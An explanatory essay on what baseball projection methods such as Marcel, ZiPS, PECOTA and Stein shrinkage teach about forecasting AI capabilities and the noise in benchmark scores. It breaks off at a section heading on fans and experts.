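# What baseball projection systems teach about forecasting AI capabilities

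## The forecasting problem in baseball and in AI

A baseball projection is a numerical forecast of a player's future statistics, produced by a fixed procedure. Paine's *The Imperfect Pursuit of a Perfect Baseball Forecast* traces preseason forecasting in the sport back to at least 1929. Baseball is useful to forecasters in other fields because anyone can check the forecasts against the results every season. Analysts have used those results to work out which procedures do well and by how much.

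AI capability forecasting is a younger field than baseball projection. It tries to predict what AI systems will be able to do, and by when, for governments, investors and laboratories that have to plan for them. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) judge the field immature, partly because few of its forecasts have reached their target dates.

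Baseball and AI forecasters both have to decide how much to trust a short, noisy record. A hitter with an excellent April may be an excellent hitter, or he may be an average one whose ground balls happened to get past the infielders. A new AI model that scores three points higher than the last one may be better, or it may have scored higher by chance. Baseball analysts have a well-tested method for this, which is to give the record partial weight, and less weight the more luck it is likely to contain.

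### What a hitter's record contains

A plate appearance is one completed turn at bat, and a regular hitter has several hundred of them in a season of about six months. Each ends in an outcome such as an out, a walk, a single or a home run. A season record is a count of those outcomes, which analysts summarize as a rate. Batting average, the oldest rate, is hits divided by at bats, which are plate appearances excluding walks and a few rarer outcomes. On-base percentage is roughly the share of plate appearances in which the hitter reaches base. Weighted on-base average, or wOBA, gives more credit for more valuable outcomes, so it measures a hitter's overall output in a single rate. The league average wOBA is about .315. Baseball people quote these rates to three decimals and call a thousandth a "point".

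A player's true talent is the rate he would show over an unlimited number of tries. Nobody can observe it directly. Colin Wyers, in The Hardball Times' *What's past is prologue*, treats observed performance as the sum of true talent, random error (commonly called luck) and bias, then drops bias to simplify the mathematics. *Banner Years*, by the analyst Tom Tango under the pseudonym Tangotigre, adds the effects of the opposing pitcher, the fielders, the ballpark and the weather.

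Luck affects batting averages more than most fans suppose. *The Future of Indirect Evidence* (Efron, 2010) uses a table of 18 hitters early in the 1970 season, each with 45 at bats. Roberto Clemente had 18 hits, an average of .400, and hit .346 over his remaining 367 at bats. Thurman Munson had 8 hits, an average of .178, and hit .316 over the rest of the season. The 18 players together averaged .265. If every at bat had an independent 26.5% chance of a hit, chance alone would give 45-at-bat averages a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of about 66 points, or .066. Over 500 at bats, it would still be about 20 points.

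Wyers made a similar comparison on a much larger scale, using every hitter with more than 100 plate appearances in a season from 1993 to 2008. He compared each hitter's on-base percentage in the first 100 plate appearances with his on-base percentage afterward. Hitters who began at .300 went on to .341, and hitters who began at .420 went on to .379. The gap shrank from 120 points to 38, about a third of its original size. The pattern holds for groups, but individual hitters varied widely, and some moved further from the average. Wyers also warns of a selection effect. Teams bench hitters who start badly unless they have other reasons to believe in them, so the slow starters who kept playing were probably better than a typical slow starter.

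Longer records contain less luck, but they still contain some. Tango found 655 three-year runs in which a hitter stayed at least 25% above the league average. Those hitters averaged 49% above it during the three years and 42% above it in the fourth. Tango attributed the drop to luck, because selecting players for three great seasons selects partly for good luck as well as talent. Several readers objected that stars also get older, and that a real loss of skill would look the same. Tango replied that he saw no big age bias in the group. The objection is still a good one, because we can't tell from a decline alone whether a player's luck has run out or the player has changed.

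### What a benchmark score contains

The AI systems at issue are general-purpose models, software that learns patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites a definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, under which a frontier model is roughly a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A model can therefore stop being a frontier model without changing.

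A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that it substitutes for testing a model on every possible input, which nobody can do. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 reported problems in real software projects. A model works as an agent, taking a series of actions with software tools to try to fix each problem, and automated tests check the fix. The score is the percentage of problems it solves, which is a little like a batting average with each task as an at bat.

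Luck affects that score in two ways. A model can answer the same question differently on different tries, and the test's makers could have drawn a different, equally good set of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates these two sources of noise. Wang gives the example of a test of 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another gets 52. Even if both models always repeat their answers, the draw of questions gives each score a standard deviation of about 5, so a gap of 2 is not meaningful.

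Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the first kind of noise. They ran each setup ten times on SWE-bench Verified, changing nothing between runs, and each setup's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the models' randomness to zero did not eliminate the variation. Developers often announce improvements of 2 or 3 points based on a single run.

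A model's score also depends on its surroundings, perhaps more than a baseball player's results do. These include the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a publicly ranked benchmark of 89 computer tasks for AI agents. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Terminal Bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's scores on it differed by 22 points between two scaffolds. It also reports that 24 of 25 neighboring pairs in the ranking differed by no more than noise.

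Faults in the test itself can also distort scores. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the same 89 tasks and repaired them. Scores rose by as much as 12 points, while the order of the 19 agents hardly changed. The defects therefore matter little for choosing between agents, but they do matter for forecasting the level of the whole field, because up to 12 points of apparent progress came from repairing the test.

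Wyers could leave this bias out, but in AI it is often too large to ignore, and averaging over more tries does not remove it. Test questions leak into training data and raise scores without any gain in ability. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, add that test results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, concludes that a score is an observation, not a property of the model, and that it depends on the model, the version of the test, the prompts, the computing budget, the scoring method and the date.

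### Three ways to make the forecast

*Simple extrapolation with shrinkage* carries the recent record forward and moves it toward a group average in proportion to its noise. The share of the record that the forecaster keeps is its reliability:

estimate = group average + reliability × (observed rate − group average)

For Efron's hitters, the reliability after 45 at bats is about one fifth, which turns Clemente's .400 into a forecast of .294. The standard baseball example is Marcel, Tango's deliberately minimal system, which combines three seasons of data with the league average and adjusts for age. Baseball Reference's *Marcel the Monkey Forecasting System* quotes Tango describing it as the minimum competence one should expect of any forecaster. In AI, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on one capability scale, finds a trend of 0.55 units a year, and extrapolates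 it to a gain of about 1.65 units over three years. This forecast uses no shrinkage, and it is not obvious what group average an AI forecaster would shrink toward.

*Expert judgment* relies on people who know the subject to weigh the evidence. According to Paine, the baseball editor at *Sports Illustrated* polled his writers on the strength of every team, then argued over the results with them until they agreed. The counterpart in AI is a survey of researchers. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2023 the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the median in a survey the year before. Betting markets and prediction markets pool such judgments, though many bettors consult formulas first.

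*Detailed models* build the forecast from more parts, which in AI are explicit causes. PECOTA, Baseball Prospectus's projection system, takes the same basic steps as Marcel but bases each player's aging curve, the expected change in performance from one age to the next, on the careers of similar past players. In AI, a 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson estimates how quickly AI would go from human level to far beyond it, based on assumptions about how far AI can replace human researchers, how fast hardware gets cheaper and how fast training gets more efficient.

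### Two measures of error

To compare these approaches, a forecaster needs a single number for how wrong each one was. The *mean absolute error* is the average size of the misses, ignoring their direction. The *root mean square error* squares each miss, averages the squares and takes the square root. Three of Efron's hitters illustrate both measures. The raw forecast below assumes that each man will keep hitting as he did in his first 45 at bats, and the shrunken forecast is Efron's. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, in points.

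| Hitter | Raw forecast | Shrunken forecast | Rest of season | Raw error | Shrunken error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .294 | .346 | +54 | −52 |
| Petrocelli | .222 | .256 | .264 | −42 | −8 |
| Munson | .178 | .247 | .316 | −138 | −69 |
| Mean absolute error | | | | 78 | 43 |
| Root mean square error | | | | 89 | 50 |

The miss on Munson accounts for 59% of the raw forecast's total absolute error and 80% of its total squared error, because squaring gives large misses more weight. Squared error therefore suits a forecaster for whom a large miss does disproportionate harm.

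Any such comparison should include a naive forecast, one that uses almost no information. Forecasting .265 for all three hitters gives a mean absolute error of 44 and a root mean square error of 55, nearly as good as shrinkage. Three hitters are far too few to rank methods. Efron reports that across all 18, shrinkage cut the total squared error of the raw averages by more than two thirds.

In Clemente's row, shrinkage missed by almost as much as the raw average did, and in the other direction. Baseball fans already knew he was an exceptional hitter, but the formula pulled his estimate toward those of 17 mostly weaker hitters. Efron calls it the Clemente problem when a method has a low total error but does badly on an unusual case.

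Even a forecaster who knew every team's true talent would make errors in predicting wins. Paine, drawing on work by Tango, puts the lowest root mean square error such a forecaster could achieve over many seasons at 6.4 wins. PECOTA's was 8.9. How much a forecaster still doesn't know is fairly measured by how far its error exceeds this minimum, which analysts can estimate in baseball.

### Where the two fields differ

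The analogy between baseball and AI may hold for one step of a forecast and fail for the next, so each step needs its own test. Some differences are obvious from the start.

Baseball provides data on hundreds of hitters a year. *In-season prediction of batting averages* (Brown, 2008) used the records of every major-league player in the 2005 season to test shrinkage more thoroughly than 18 players allowed. Frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers, in part because building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The measurements also come from few sources. In the record of AI progress that Costa assembled, 73% of the quantitative results came from a single measurement program.

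The rules of baseball change slowly, and a single in one season is much the same as a single in the next. AI tests, however, change while forecasters are using them. Terminal-Bench has reached version 4.0, which changed the time and computing power allowed for tasks, fixed some tasks, and removed others that were saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tasks to distinguish between them.

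Baseball projections can be checked within months. Some AI forecasts, such as next year's score on a given benchmark, can be checked almost as quickly, but the ones governments care about most can extend decades ahead, and nobody has a track record on them.

Finally, most baseball projections estimate how players differ from an average that changes little, while most AI forecasts estimate how the whole field will change. Efron's 18 hitters averaged .265 over their first 45 at bats and .265 over the rest of the season. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions across many subjects, leading models' scores rose from about 44% in 2020 to more than 86% by 2024.

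## Build a minimal baseball projection

Tom Tango posted the full method for Marcel's hitter projections in March 2004, in *The 2004 Marcels* (TangoTiger, 2004). He named the system after the monkey in the television comedy *Friends*, and he wanted it to do only what a monkey could do. It needs three seasons of ordinary batting totals, the league's totals for the same seasons and each player's year of birth. FanGraphs' *Behind the Monkey* points out that Marcel ignores injuries, minor-league records and ballparks, yet has been hard to beat.

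### The recipe

1. Multiply last season's totals by 5, the previous season's by 4 and those of the season before that by 3, then add them up. Do this for plate appearances as well as for home runs, walks and every other statistic.
2. Work out how an average hitter would have performed in the same seasons, and add 1,200 plate appearances of that performance.
3. Divide each total by the total plate appearances to get a rate.
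4. Project playing time as half of last season's plate appearances, plus a tenth of the previous season's, plus 200. Multiply each rate by the result.
5. Adjust everything except playing time for age. Add 0.6% for each year the player is under 29, or subtract 0.3% for each year he is over 29.
6. Rescale the projections to last season's league average.

A 25-year-old therefore gains 2.4% and a 35-year-old loses 1.8%, a rough stand-in for the aging curves that fuller systems estimate. The last step means Marcel doesn't forecast changes in the league as a whole. If hitters across the league start hitting more home runs, its home run projections will be too low.

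One reader thought the forecast for Carlos Beltrán, a Kansas City Royals outfielder, looked wrong. Beltrán had averaged 26 home runs over three seasons, but Marcel projected 22. Tango replied with the full calculation.

| Season | Home runs | Plate appearances | League home run rate | Weight | Weighted home runs | Weighted plate appearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 24 | 680 | .0300 | 3 | 72 | 2,040 |
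| 2002 | 29 | 722 | .0279 | 4 | 116 | 2,888 |
| 2003 | 26 | 602 | .0285 | 5 | 130 | 3,010 |
| Total | | | | | 318 | 7,938 |

An average hitter would have hit 228 home runs in those 7,938 weighted plate appearances, or 34.4 in 1,200. Adding that to Beltrán's record gives 352.4 home runs in 9,138 plate appearances, a rate of .0386. His projected playing time is 0.5 × 602 + 0.1 × 722 + 200 = 573 plate appearances, and 573 × .0386 is 22 home runs. Beltrán was 27, so the age adjustment adds only about a quarter of a home run.

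Most of the drop from 26 home runs to 22 comes from playing time. Beltrán had averaged 668 plate appearances, almost 100 more than Marcel projected, and 668 at the projected rate would give him 26 home runs. Shrinkage lowered his rate only from .0401 to .0386, which lowers the projection by less than one home run.

The shrinkage is small because Beltrán's own record supplies most of the total. His reliability is 7,938 / 9,138, or .87. A hitter with only 100 plate appearances in each of the three seasons has a weighted total of 500 + 400 + 300 = 1,200, so his reliability is .50. If he had matched Beltrán's rate of .0401 in the same league, Marcel would project him at .0344. A rookie with no major-league record has a reliability of zero and gets the league average.

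The playing-time formula also shrinks its projections. It projects 500 plate appearances for a hitter who bats 500 times every year, but 260 for one who bats 100 times a year.

Tango had a basis for the 1,200. His 2003 post introducing Marcel gave the weights as 5/4/3/2, where the 2 stood for two 600-plate-appearance seasons of league-average hitting. For a regular with 600 plate appearances a year, the league average makes up 1,200 of the 8,400 weighted plate appearances, or one seventh. The star hitters in Tangotigre's *Banner Years* lost the same fraction of their advantage, falling from 49% above the league to 42%.

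### How much to shrink

You can also calculate the right amount of shrinkage for any statistic. *Regression to the Mean*, a set of university lecture notes, calculates it from two variances (squared standard deviations). The first is σ², the variance of the noise in a single trial, such as a plate appearance. Averaging over n independent trials reduces it to σ²/n. The second is τ², the variance of true talent across the league, where the average talent is μ₀.

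With x̄ for a player's observed average over n trials and r for his unknown reliability, the shrinkage formula becomes:

estimate = μ₀ + r(x̄ − μ₀)

This estimate makes two kinds of error. It throws away a share 1 − r of the player's real difference from the average, and it keeps a share r of his luck. If talent and luck are independent, the expected squared error is the sum of the two parts:

(1 − r)²τ² + r²σ²/n

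A larger r shrinks the first part and enlarges the second. Setting the derivative to zero finds the best compromise, where (1 − r)τ² = rσ²/n. Solving for r gives:

r = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n) = n / (n + c), where c = σ²/τ²

Putting this back into the estimate gives the usual form of the formula:

estimate = (n·x̄ + c·μ₀) / (n + c)

The formula adds c trials of average performance to the player's record, as Marcel does with its 1,200 plate appearances. When n equals c, the reliability is one half. *Regression to the Mean* derives the same formula from Bayes' rule by treating the league's spread of talent as what a forecaster knows about a player before he bats. If talent and luck both follow a bell curve, no other estimate has a lower expected squared error.

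Analysts can estimate τ² by subtracting the variance that luck alone would produce from the variance of players' observed averages. The Hardball Times' *Regression with Changing Talent Levels* estimates τ² at .00091 for on-base percentage, using hitters with at least 500 plate appearances in a season from 2000 to 2016. That is a standard deviation of about 30 points. A plate appearance either puts the hitter on base or doesn't, so at a rate near .330 its noise variance is .33 × .67, or about .221. Dividing .221 by .00091 gives a c of about 240 plate appearances.

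Other statistics need very different constants. Derek Carty, writing for Baseball Prospectus, split hitters' records from 2000 to 2010 into random halves and estimated how large each half had to be for the two to correlate at .5. That size equals c. It was 100 plate appearances for strikeout rate and 168 for walk rate. For batting average on balls in play, the share of balls hit into the field of play that become hits, it was 1,126 balls in play, more than two seasons' worth.

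Hitters differ a lot in how often they strike out, so talent accounts for much of the variation and c is small. They differ much less in how often their batted balls fall for hits. After one full season, a hitter's strikeout rate has a reliability of about .86, and his average on balls in play only about .29. Carty also warns against treating values of c as thresholds, as many writers had done. A strikeout rate from 99 plate appearances is almost as informative as one from 100, and at 100 the best estimate still gives league average half the weight.

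Marcel uses the same constant, 1,200 plate appearances, for every hitting statistic. Because Marcel counts each plate appearance from last season five times, the constant is equivalent to 240 of them. That is about right for on-base percentage, too much for strikeouts and far too little for balls in play. Tango preferred separate constants but thought that explaining them "would take an extra paragraph".

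### Why old seasons count for less

*Banner Years* tested the value of recent seasons with two groups of 61 hitters. One group had a great season followed by two average ones, and hit 9% above the league in the fourth year. The other group had its great season last, and hit 13% above the league the next year. The more recent great season predicted better hitting, but only by four percentage points. Marcel's weights, applied to the two groups' averages, give 8% and 13%. This checks the arithmetic more than it tests the weights, because Tango had chosen them to fit data like these.

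Old seasons count for less because true talent changes. A commenter on Tango's 2003 post, signing as AED, worked out what follows if talent takes a random walk, moving up or down by an unpredictable amount each year. Last season's results then differ from next season's talent because of luck and one year of drift. Results from three years back have the same amount of luck but three years of drift. Weighting each season in inverse proportion to its total variance therefore gives older seasons less weight.

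Suppose one year's drift has a third of the variance of one season's luck. The last three seasons then have total variances of 4/3, 5/3 and 6/3, in units of one season's luck. Their inverses are in the ratio 5 to 4 to 3.3, almost exactly Marcel's weights. (This treats the seasons as independent, which is only roughly true because older seasons share some of the same drift.)

The best weights also depend on how much data each period contains. The Hardball Times' *The Math of Weighting Past Results* simulated teams whose true talent had a correlation of .9 from one season to the next. The best estimate of a team's current talent gave the older season 62% of the weight of the newer one. When each period was a single game instead of a 162-game season, with the same correlation, the best weight for the older game was 90% of the newer game's. An analyst needs the older results more when the periods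 are short, because a single game reveals little about a team's talent.

*Projections* (Powers, 2024) states the opposite, that noisier data call for less weight on old seasons. But its reason, that noisy seasons need to be pooled more, supports giving old seasons more weight.

Talent can't follow a pure random walk forever, because the gap between the best and worst hitters would keep growing. *Regression with Changing Talent Levels* finds no sign of that in the major leagues and concludes that talent itself tends to drift back toward the average. A longer-range forecast therefore needs somewhat more shrinkage than an estimate of a player's current talent.

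### Stein's paradox

The derivation above assumed that the players' talents come from one league with a known average and spread. In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein showed that shrinkage can reduce total error without that assumption.

Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, considered a forecaster with one noisy measurement of each of several unknown quantities. The noise follows a bell curve with the same known variance for each quantity. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. With one or two quantities, no other method has a lower expected total squared error for every possible set of true values. Stein proved that with three or more, such a method exists.

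The result is a paradox because the quantities need not be related. They could be a hitter's batting average, the rainfall in Lisbon and the weight of a ship, once the forecaster has put them on scales with equal noise. In Stein's roughly geometric explanation, the forecaster chooses any fixed starting point before seeing the data. Noise tends to push the measurements, taken together, further from that point than the true values are, so pulling them back toward it reduces the total error on average. The gain is large if the starting point is close to the true values and almost zero if it is far from them, but even a bad starting point doesn't increase the expected total error if the forecaster sets the amount of shrinkage properly.

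James and Stein published a simple rule for setting it in 1961. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, used a version that shrinks toward the average of the measurements themselves:

estimate = average + (1 − (k − 3)s²/V) × (measurement − average)

There are k measurements (at least four), each with noise variance s². V is the sum of their squared distances from their average. If the measurements are much further apart than noise can explain, V is large and the formula barely changes them.

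Their example was the table of 18 hitters from April 1970. The hitters' averages had a standard deviation of 70 points, barely more than luck would produce. With k at 18, s² at about .0043 and V at about .083, the reliability is about one fifth. Efron and Morris first transformed the averages to equalize their noise, so their estimate for Roberto Clemente is .290, while Efron's later version gives .294.

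Shrinkage cut the total squared error by more than two thirds and brought the estimate closer to the hitter's average for the rest of the season in 15 of 18 cases. It moved the estimate further away for Clemente, Swoboda and Rodriguez. Efron and Morris had deliberately included Clemente as an extreme case that should be hard for the method. The other 17 were all the players whom the *New York Times* listed with exactly 45 at bats on either of two dates. But the size of the gain is specific to this small sample, and a group with more varied talent would gain less.

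The theorem guarantees a lower expected total error, but not a lower error for any one hitter. Stein pointed out that unrelated quantities can't make a single quantity easier to estimate, so reducing the total error has to increase the error for some hitters. With 18 quantities, the expected squared error for one of them can be about four and a half times what it would be without shrinkage. Stein also noted that a forecaster who cares only about the largest single miss may gain little or nothing.

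Efron and Morris capped how far shrinkage could move any hitter's estimate, so that unusual hitters would not be pulled too far toward the average. One version of the cap gave Clemente .351, close to the .346 he went on to hit. The same cap lowered Thurman Munson's estimate from .244 to .218, and he hit .316. Nobody could tell from 45 at bats that Clemente was exceptional and Munson merely unlucky, but Clemente's earlier seasons showed that he was.

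### Which average to shrink toward

Stein suggested dividing a large collection into smaller groups and shrinking the estimates within each. Baseball analysts have argued for years about how to choose the groups, especially for stars.

A FanGraphs article argued that Albert Pujols, then perhaps the best hitter in baseball, would regress to his own "superhuman" line rather than a league-average one. This combines two separate ideas. Shrinking a bad month toward his own past gives weight to older data, which any projection that uses several seasons already does. Shrinking his whole record toward the league average allows for the chance that the record overstates his ability, an error that the record itself can't correct.

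Colin Wyers worked through both in The Hardball Times. Pujols had an on-base percentage of .426 over 5,800 plate appearances, and Wyers imagined a poor stretch of .320 over the next 100. Pooling the two gives .424. Wyers put the noise in that figure at 6 points and the spread of true talent at 25 points, and shrinking toward the league average of .356 lowered the estimate to .420. Tango, commenting on the article, guessed .417 because he discounted the older plate appearances, which gave the league average more weight. With a record this long, the two estimates differ by only 3 points.

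One reader who commented under *Tango's 11 points to think about* (TangoTiger, 2004) rejected the principle, seeing no reason why a regular's true talent should depend on how other people hit. The forecaster's estimate of that talent should depend on other hitters, even though the talent itself doesn't, because their records show how rare a true .424 hitter is. The reader accepted this for groups but called it meaningless for one player. Tango answered with an invented example in which a hitter with an observed .440 has a best estimate of .430 and a 20% chance of being truly better than .440. Under shrinkage, a particular star may still have been unlucky, but good luck is more likely because many more hitters are below his level than above it.

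A forecaster can also use a group other than the league. A commenter signing as MGL explained under *Banner Years* that the forecaster may choose the group by anything he knows about the player, such as his position, height or batting side, except the statistic he is trying to estimate. Putting a .320 hitter among "good hitters" because he hit .320 assumes that he is a good hitter, which is what the forecaster is trying to find out.

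Marcel's single group produces some odd results. It projected 3 home runs for Jason Tyner, a hitter with almost no power, and a reader of *The 2004 Marcels* cited this as a reason to use one's own judgment. Shrinking his projection toward the average for other small, fast hitters would have helped. But a narrower group leaves fewer players from which to estimate the average and spread, and the analyst has to decide who belongs in it.

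Playing time may be the most useful way to divide hitters. In a comment on Tango's 2003 post, AED noted that players with 100 to 200 at bats in a season averaged about .240, and those with more than 500 averaged about .285. Some of that gap is luck, since managers give more at bats to whoever is hitting well, but some of it reflects what teams know about their players. For a hitter with a reliability of .50, using the higher group average instead of the lower one raises the estimate by 22 points. For Pujols, raising the group's on-base percentage from .356 to .380 would raise his estimate by about one point.

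## What detail and human judgment have added in baseball

Marcel leaves out most of what people know about a baseball player. Analysts have built richer systems that include some of that information, and fans, journalists and bookmakers have made their own forecasts. Reviewers compare many of these forecasts with Marcel's after the season. The richer systems have generally had a small advantage, much of it from players with short major-league records.

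### How PECOTA, ZiPS and Steamer extend Marcel

Steamer stays closest to Marcel. Jared Cross, a Brooklyn high school science teacher, developed it with two former students, according to *Steamer*, an entry in Major League Baseball's online glossary. Like Marcel, it takes a weighted average of past seasons and shrinks it toward the league average. Marcel uses one set of constants, but Steamer's makers use past players' records to fit the weights and the amount of shrinkage separately for each statistic, as Beyond the Box Score's *A guide to the projection systems* explains.

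ZiPS, by the baseball writer Dan Szymborski, weights four seasons for most hitters, in the ratio 8/5/4/3. It replaces Marcel's fixed age adjustment with one based on the later careers of similar players. *The 2026 ZiPS Projections Are Almost Here!* describes a database of about 185,000 hitter baselines, each an estimate of how good one hitter was at one point in his career. The program finds a large group of baselines close to the player's own. It measures closeness by Mahalanobis distance, which puts all the statistics on a common scale and avoids double-counting those that rise and fall together. For Cal Raleigh, a catcher with unusual power, the group includes Johnny Bench in the early 1970s and dozens of other sluggers, many of them catchers. ZiPS uses what those players did next to forecast how Raleigh will develop.

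Szymborski never changes a ZiPS projection by hand, even when he thinks his opinion would improve it. He wants users to know that the number comes only from data, so they can add their own judgment without counting his as well.

PECOTA, which Nate Silver created for Baseball Prospectus, also relies on comparable players, but it chooses them more narrowly, matching on body type, position and age as well as performance. It gives the closest matches the most weight. PECOTA uses the spread of the matched players' later results to project a range of outcomes for each player. It also gives each player a breakout rate, the estimated chance that he will beat his recent baseline by at least 20%.

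Unlike Marcel, all three systems can also draw on minor-league records, which analysts translate into major-league equivalents.

### Where the detail paid off in 2014

In The Hardball Times' *Evaluating The 2014 Projection Systems*, Dan Meyer compared five systems' projections of wOBA with the actual 2014 results for about 640 hitters. He weighted each error by the hitter's plate appearances. The fifth system, Oliver, places particular emphasis on translating minor-league statistics. The table gives the mean absolute errors.

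| System | All hitters | Rookies (up to 300 career plate appearances) | 300 to 1,800 | Veterans (over 1,800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZiPS | .0274 | .0290 | .0278 | .0269 |
| Steamer | .0277 | .0282 | .0285 | .0271 |
| PECOTA | .0279 | .0303 | .0273 | .0278 |
| Oliver | .0280 | .0293 | .0282 | .0276 |
| Marcel | .0289 | .0346 | .0296 | .0271 |

ZiPS's error was 1.5 points of wOBA lower than Marcel's, a reduction of about 5%. Among veterans, Marcel tied Steamer and beat PECOTA. All the systems have several major-league seasons of data on a veteran, and analyzing those seasons more elaborately barely improved the projections.

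Among rookies, Marcel's error was 6.4 points larger than Steamer's. Detail paid most where it brought in new data, in this case minor-league records.

Part of the rookie gap has a simpler cause, which is that Marcel treats an unknown player as average. The rookies hit .291 as a group, while Marcel projected .307 and the other systems projected about .297. Meyer gave any player missing from the other systems a wOBA 20 points below the league average, which is close to what such players usually hit. For Marcel, he followed Tango's instructions and used the league average. Players without a projection accounted for 11.7% of all plate appearances for Marcel and under 3% for every other system. Shrinking rookies' projections toward a rookie average would have closed some of the gap without using minor-league statistics.

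The test offers little evidence that elaborate aging curves improve projections. For hitters aged 30 and over, PECOTA, which bases its aging curves on comparable players, had the same error as Marcel, which applies a flat adjustment of 0.3% a year. ZiPS, which also uses comparable players, did best in that group, but only by about a point.

One season isn't enough to rank systems this close together. Will Larson collects projections from many sources and scores them every year. His *Comparing 2011 Hitter Forecasts* found that Marcel had the lowest root mean square error for the second year running. A year later, his *Evaluating 2012 Projections* reported that Marcel was among the worst.

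Marcel improves on simply repeating last season's numbers by much more than the best systems improve on Marcel. RotoValue's *Expanded 2013 wOBA Projections Comparison* (2014) scored the systems on 310 hitters and included a forecast that each hitter would repeat his previous season. That forecast had a mean absolute error of .0295, against .0245 for Marcel and .0232 for the best system, a version of Steamer. Marcel, with a few lines of arithmetic, therefore achieved about four fifths of the best system's improvement over the repeat forecast.

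### The margin over "everyone is average"

Another naive forecast gives every player the league average. FanGraphs' *Reviewing OOPSY's Debut Season* (2025) used it to score the 2025 projections, including those of OOPSY, a new system that adds measurements of how fast hitters swing the bat. The review calculated each system's margin over the naive forecast from the two root mean square errors:

margin = √(naive error² − system error²)

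Among single systems, ZiPS had the largest margin for hitters, at .0238 of wOBA. Steamer had the largest for pitchers, at .0216, measured on the wOBA of the batters they faced. The other systems were close behind, and a plain average of four systems did better than any single system.

The formula squares the errors first because the variances of independent sources of variation add. Suppose a system is right on average at every level, so that the hitters it projects at .350 do average .350. The variance of the results then equals the variance of the forecasts plus the variance of the misses. The naive forecast's squared error is the variance of the results, and the system's squared error is the variance of the misses, so the margin is the standard deviation of the system's forecasts. If ZiPS met that condition, a margin of .0238 means that its forecasts had a standard deviation of about 24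 points and that the differences it projected between hitters matched real differences on average.

The same result looks smaller when one error is simply subtracted from the other. If the naive forecast's error were 40 points, a margin of 23.8 would mean the system's error was about 32, only a fifth lower.

Baseball Prospectus tested nine systems on 2014 hitters using OPS, a crude measure of hitting that adds on-base percentage to slugging percentage (total bases per at bat). Among hitters with more than 200 plate appearances, guessing the league average for everyone missed by 120 points on average, and the systems missed by 80 to 100. The article concluded that projections were better than randomness "but not by all that much". One reader replied that anyone who used the flat guess in fantasy baseball, where people draft real players and compete on their statistics, would finish last by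 a massive margin. The reader has a point, because the flat guess gives every player the same number, so even a modest reduction in error can contain all the information a team needs to choose between players.

The 2025 results also loosely fit the idea that new data matter more than new formulas. THE BAT X, which uses camera and radar measurements of batted balls, ranked second among single systems for veteran hitters but did much worse for rookies. The review suggests this is because such measurements are more readily available for major leaguers. OOPSY, which uses bat-speed data, came second for both hitters and pitchers in its first season but did not beat ZiPS.

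### Playing time: a formula against informed people

Human judgment seems well suited to predicting playing time, because people know who has lost his job, who has had surgery and which prospect a team plans to promote. Marcel's formula uses only how often a player batted in the last two seasons.

Zimmerman's *2024 Projection Review* compared about 20 sets of projections, gathered just before the 2024 season, for 160 hitters whom fantasy players had drafted early. Marcel projected plate appearances most accurately, with a root mean square error of 142, compared with 153 for ZiPS and 168 for FanGraphs' Depth Charts. Depth Charts are the human-adjusted entry. FanGraphs' *All the 2026 Projections Are In!* describes them as an equal blend of Steamer and ZiPS with separate playing-time projections, and its *FANS vs the Depth Charts* explains that the site's staff allocate the playing time.

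In a slightly larger group of 168 hitters, projecting 510 plate appearances for everyone also produced a smaller error than Depth Charts, 162 compared with 169. Zimmerman chose 510 with hindsight, so nobody could have made this forecast in advance, but the result shows how little the adjustments had helped.

Most of the error came from optimism about playing time. Marcel's total for the 160 hitters was about 800 plate appearances too low, while the other projections were about 10,000 too high, or roughly 60 per hitter. Zimmerman then scaled each projection for the larger group by the percentage that would have minimized its error. Depth Charts' error fell from 169 to 149, and most of the others ended up between 146 and 151. People had ranked the hitters about as well as the computers had, but expected nearly all of them to play more than they did.

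The excess came largely from players who had a good reason for missing time. Depth Charts projected 630 plate appearances each for Mike Trout and Trevor Story, both injury risks. A companion article on batting statistics, also part of FanGraphs' *2024 Projection Review*, listed the hitters whose plate appearances in an average of four popular projections most exceeded Marcel's. Nearly all were prospects or players returning from injury. The average was 81 plate appearances higher than Marcel for Evan Carter, a young outfielder, and 75 higher for Rhys Hoskins, who was returning from injury. Marcel's formula counts missed games whatever the reason, whereas a person can think of reasons why last year's injury won't happen again.

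The sample favored Marcel in two ways. It excluded players without major-league records, whom Marcel can't project, and it consisted of hitters drafted because people expected them to play a lot. Groups chosen for high expectations tend to fall short of them. But the problem extended beyond that sample. From 2021 to 2024, Steamer's projections were too high by an average of 38 plate appearances for regulars and 46 for hitters between regular and part-time roles. FanGraphs' *2022 Projection Accuracy* also found that ZiPS, which used no human input, was near the top on playing time, although Szymborski doesn't intend it as a playing-time forecast.

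On batting average, though, ZiPS beat Marcel in 2024, with an error of .0407 against .0420. One fantasy writer's personal projections came last, at .0439. Marcel was very slightly ahead of ZiPS on home runs per plate appearance, and its good playing-time projections helped it project totals. For runs scored plus runs batted in, Marcel tied for first with an error of 58, while ZiPS had 67 and Depth Charts 71.

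### Fans and professional experts

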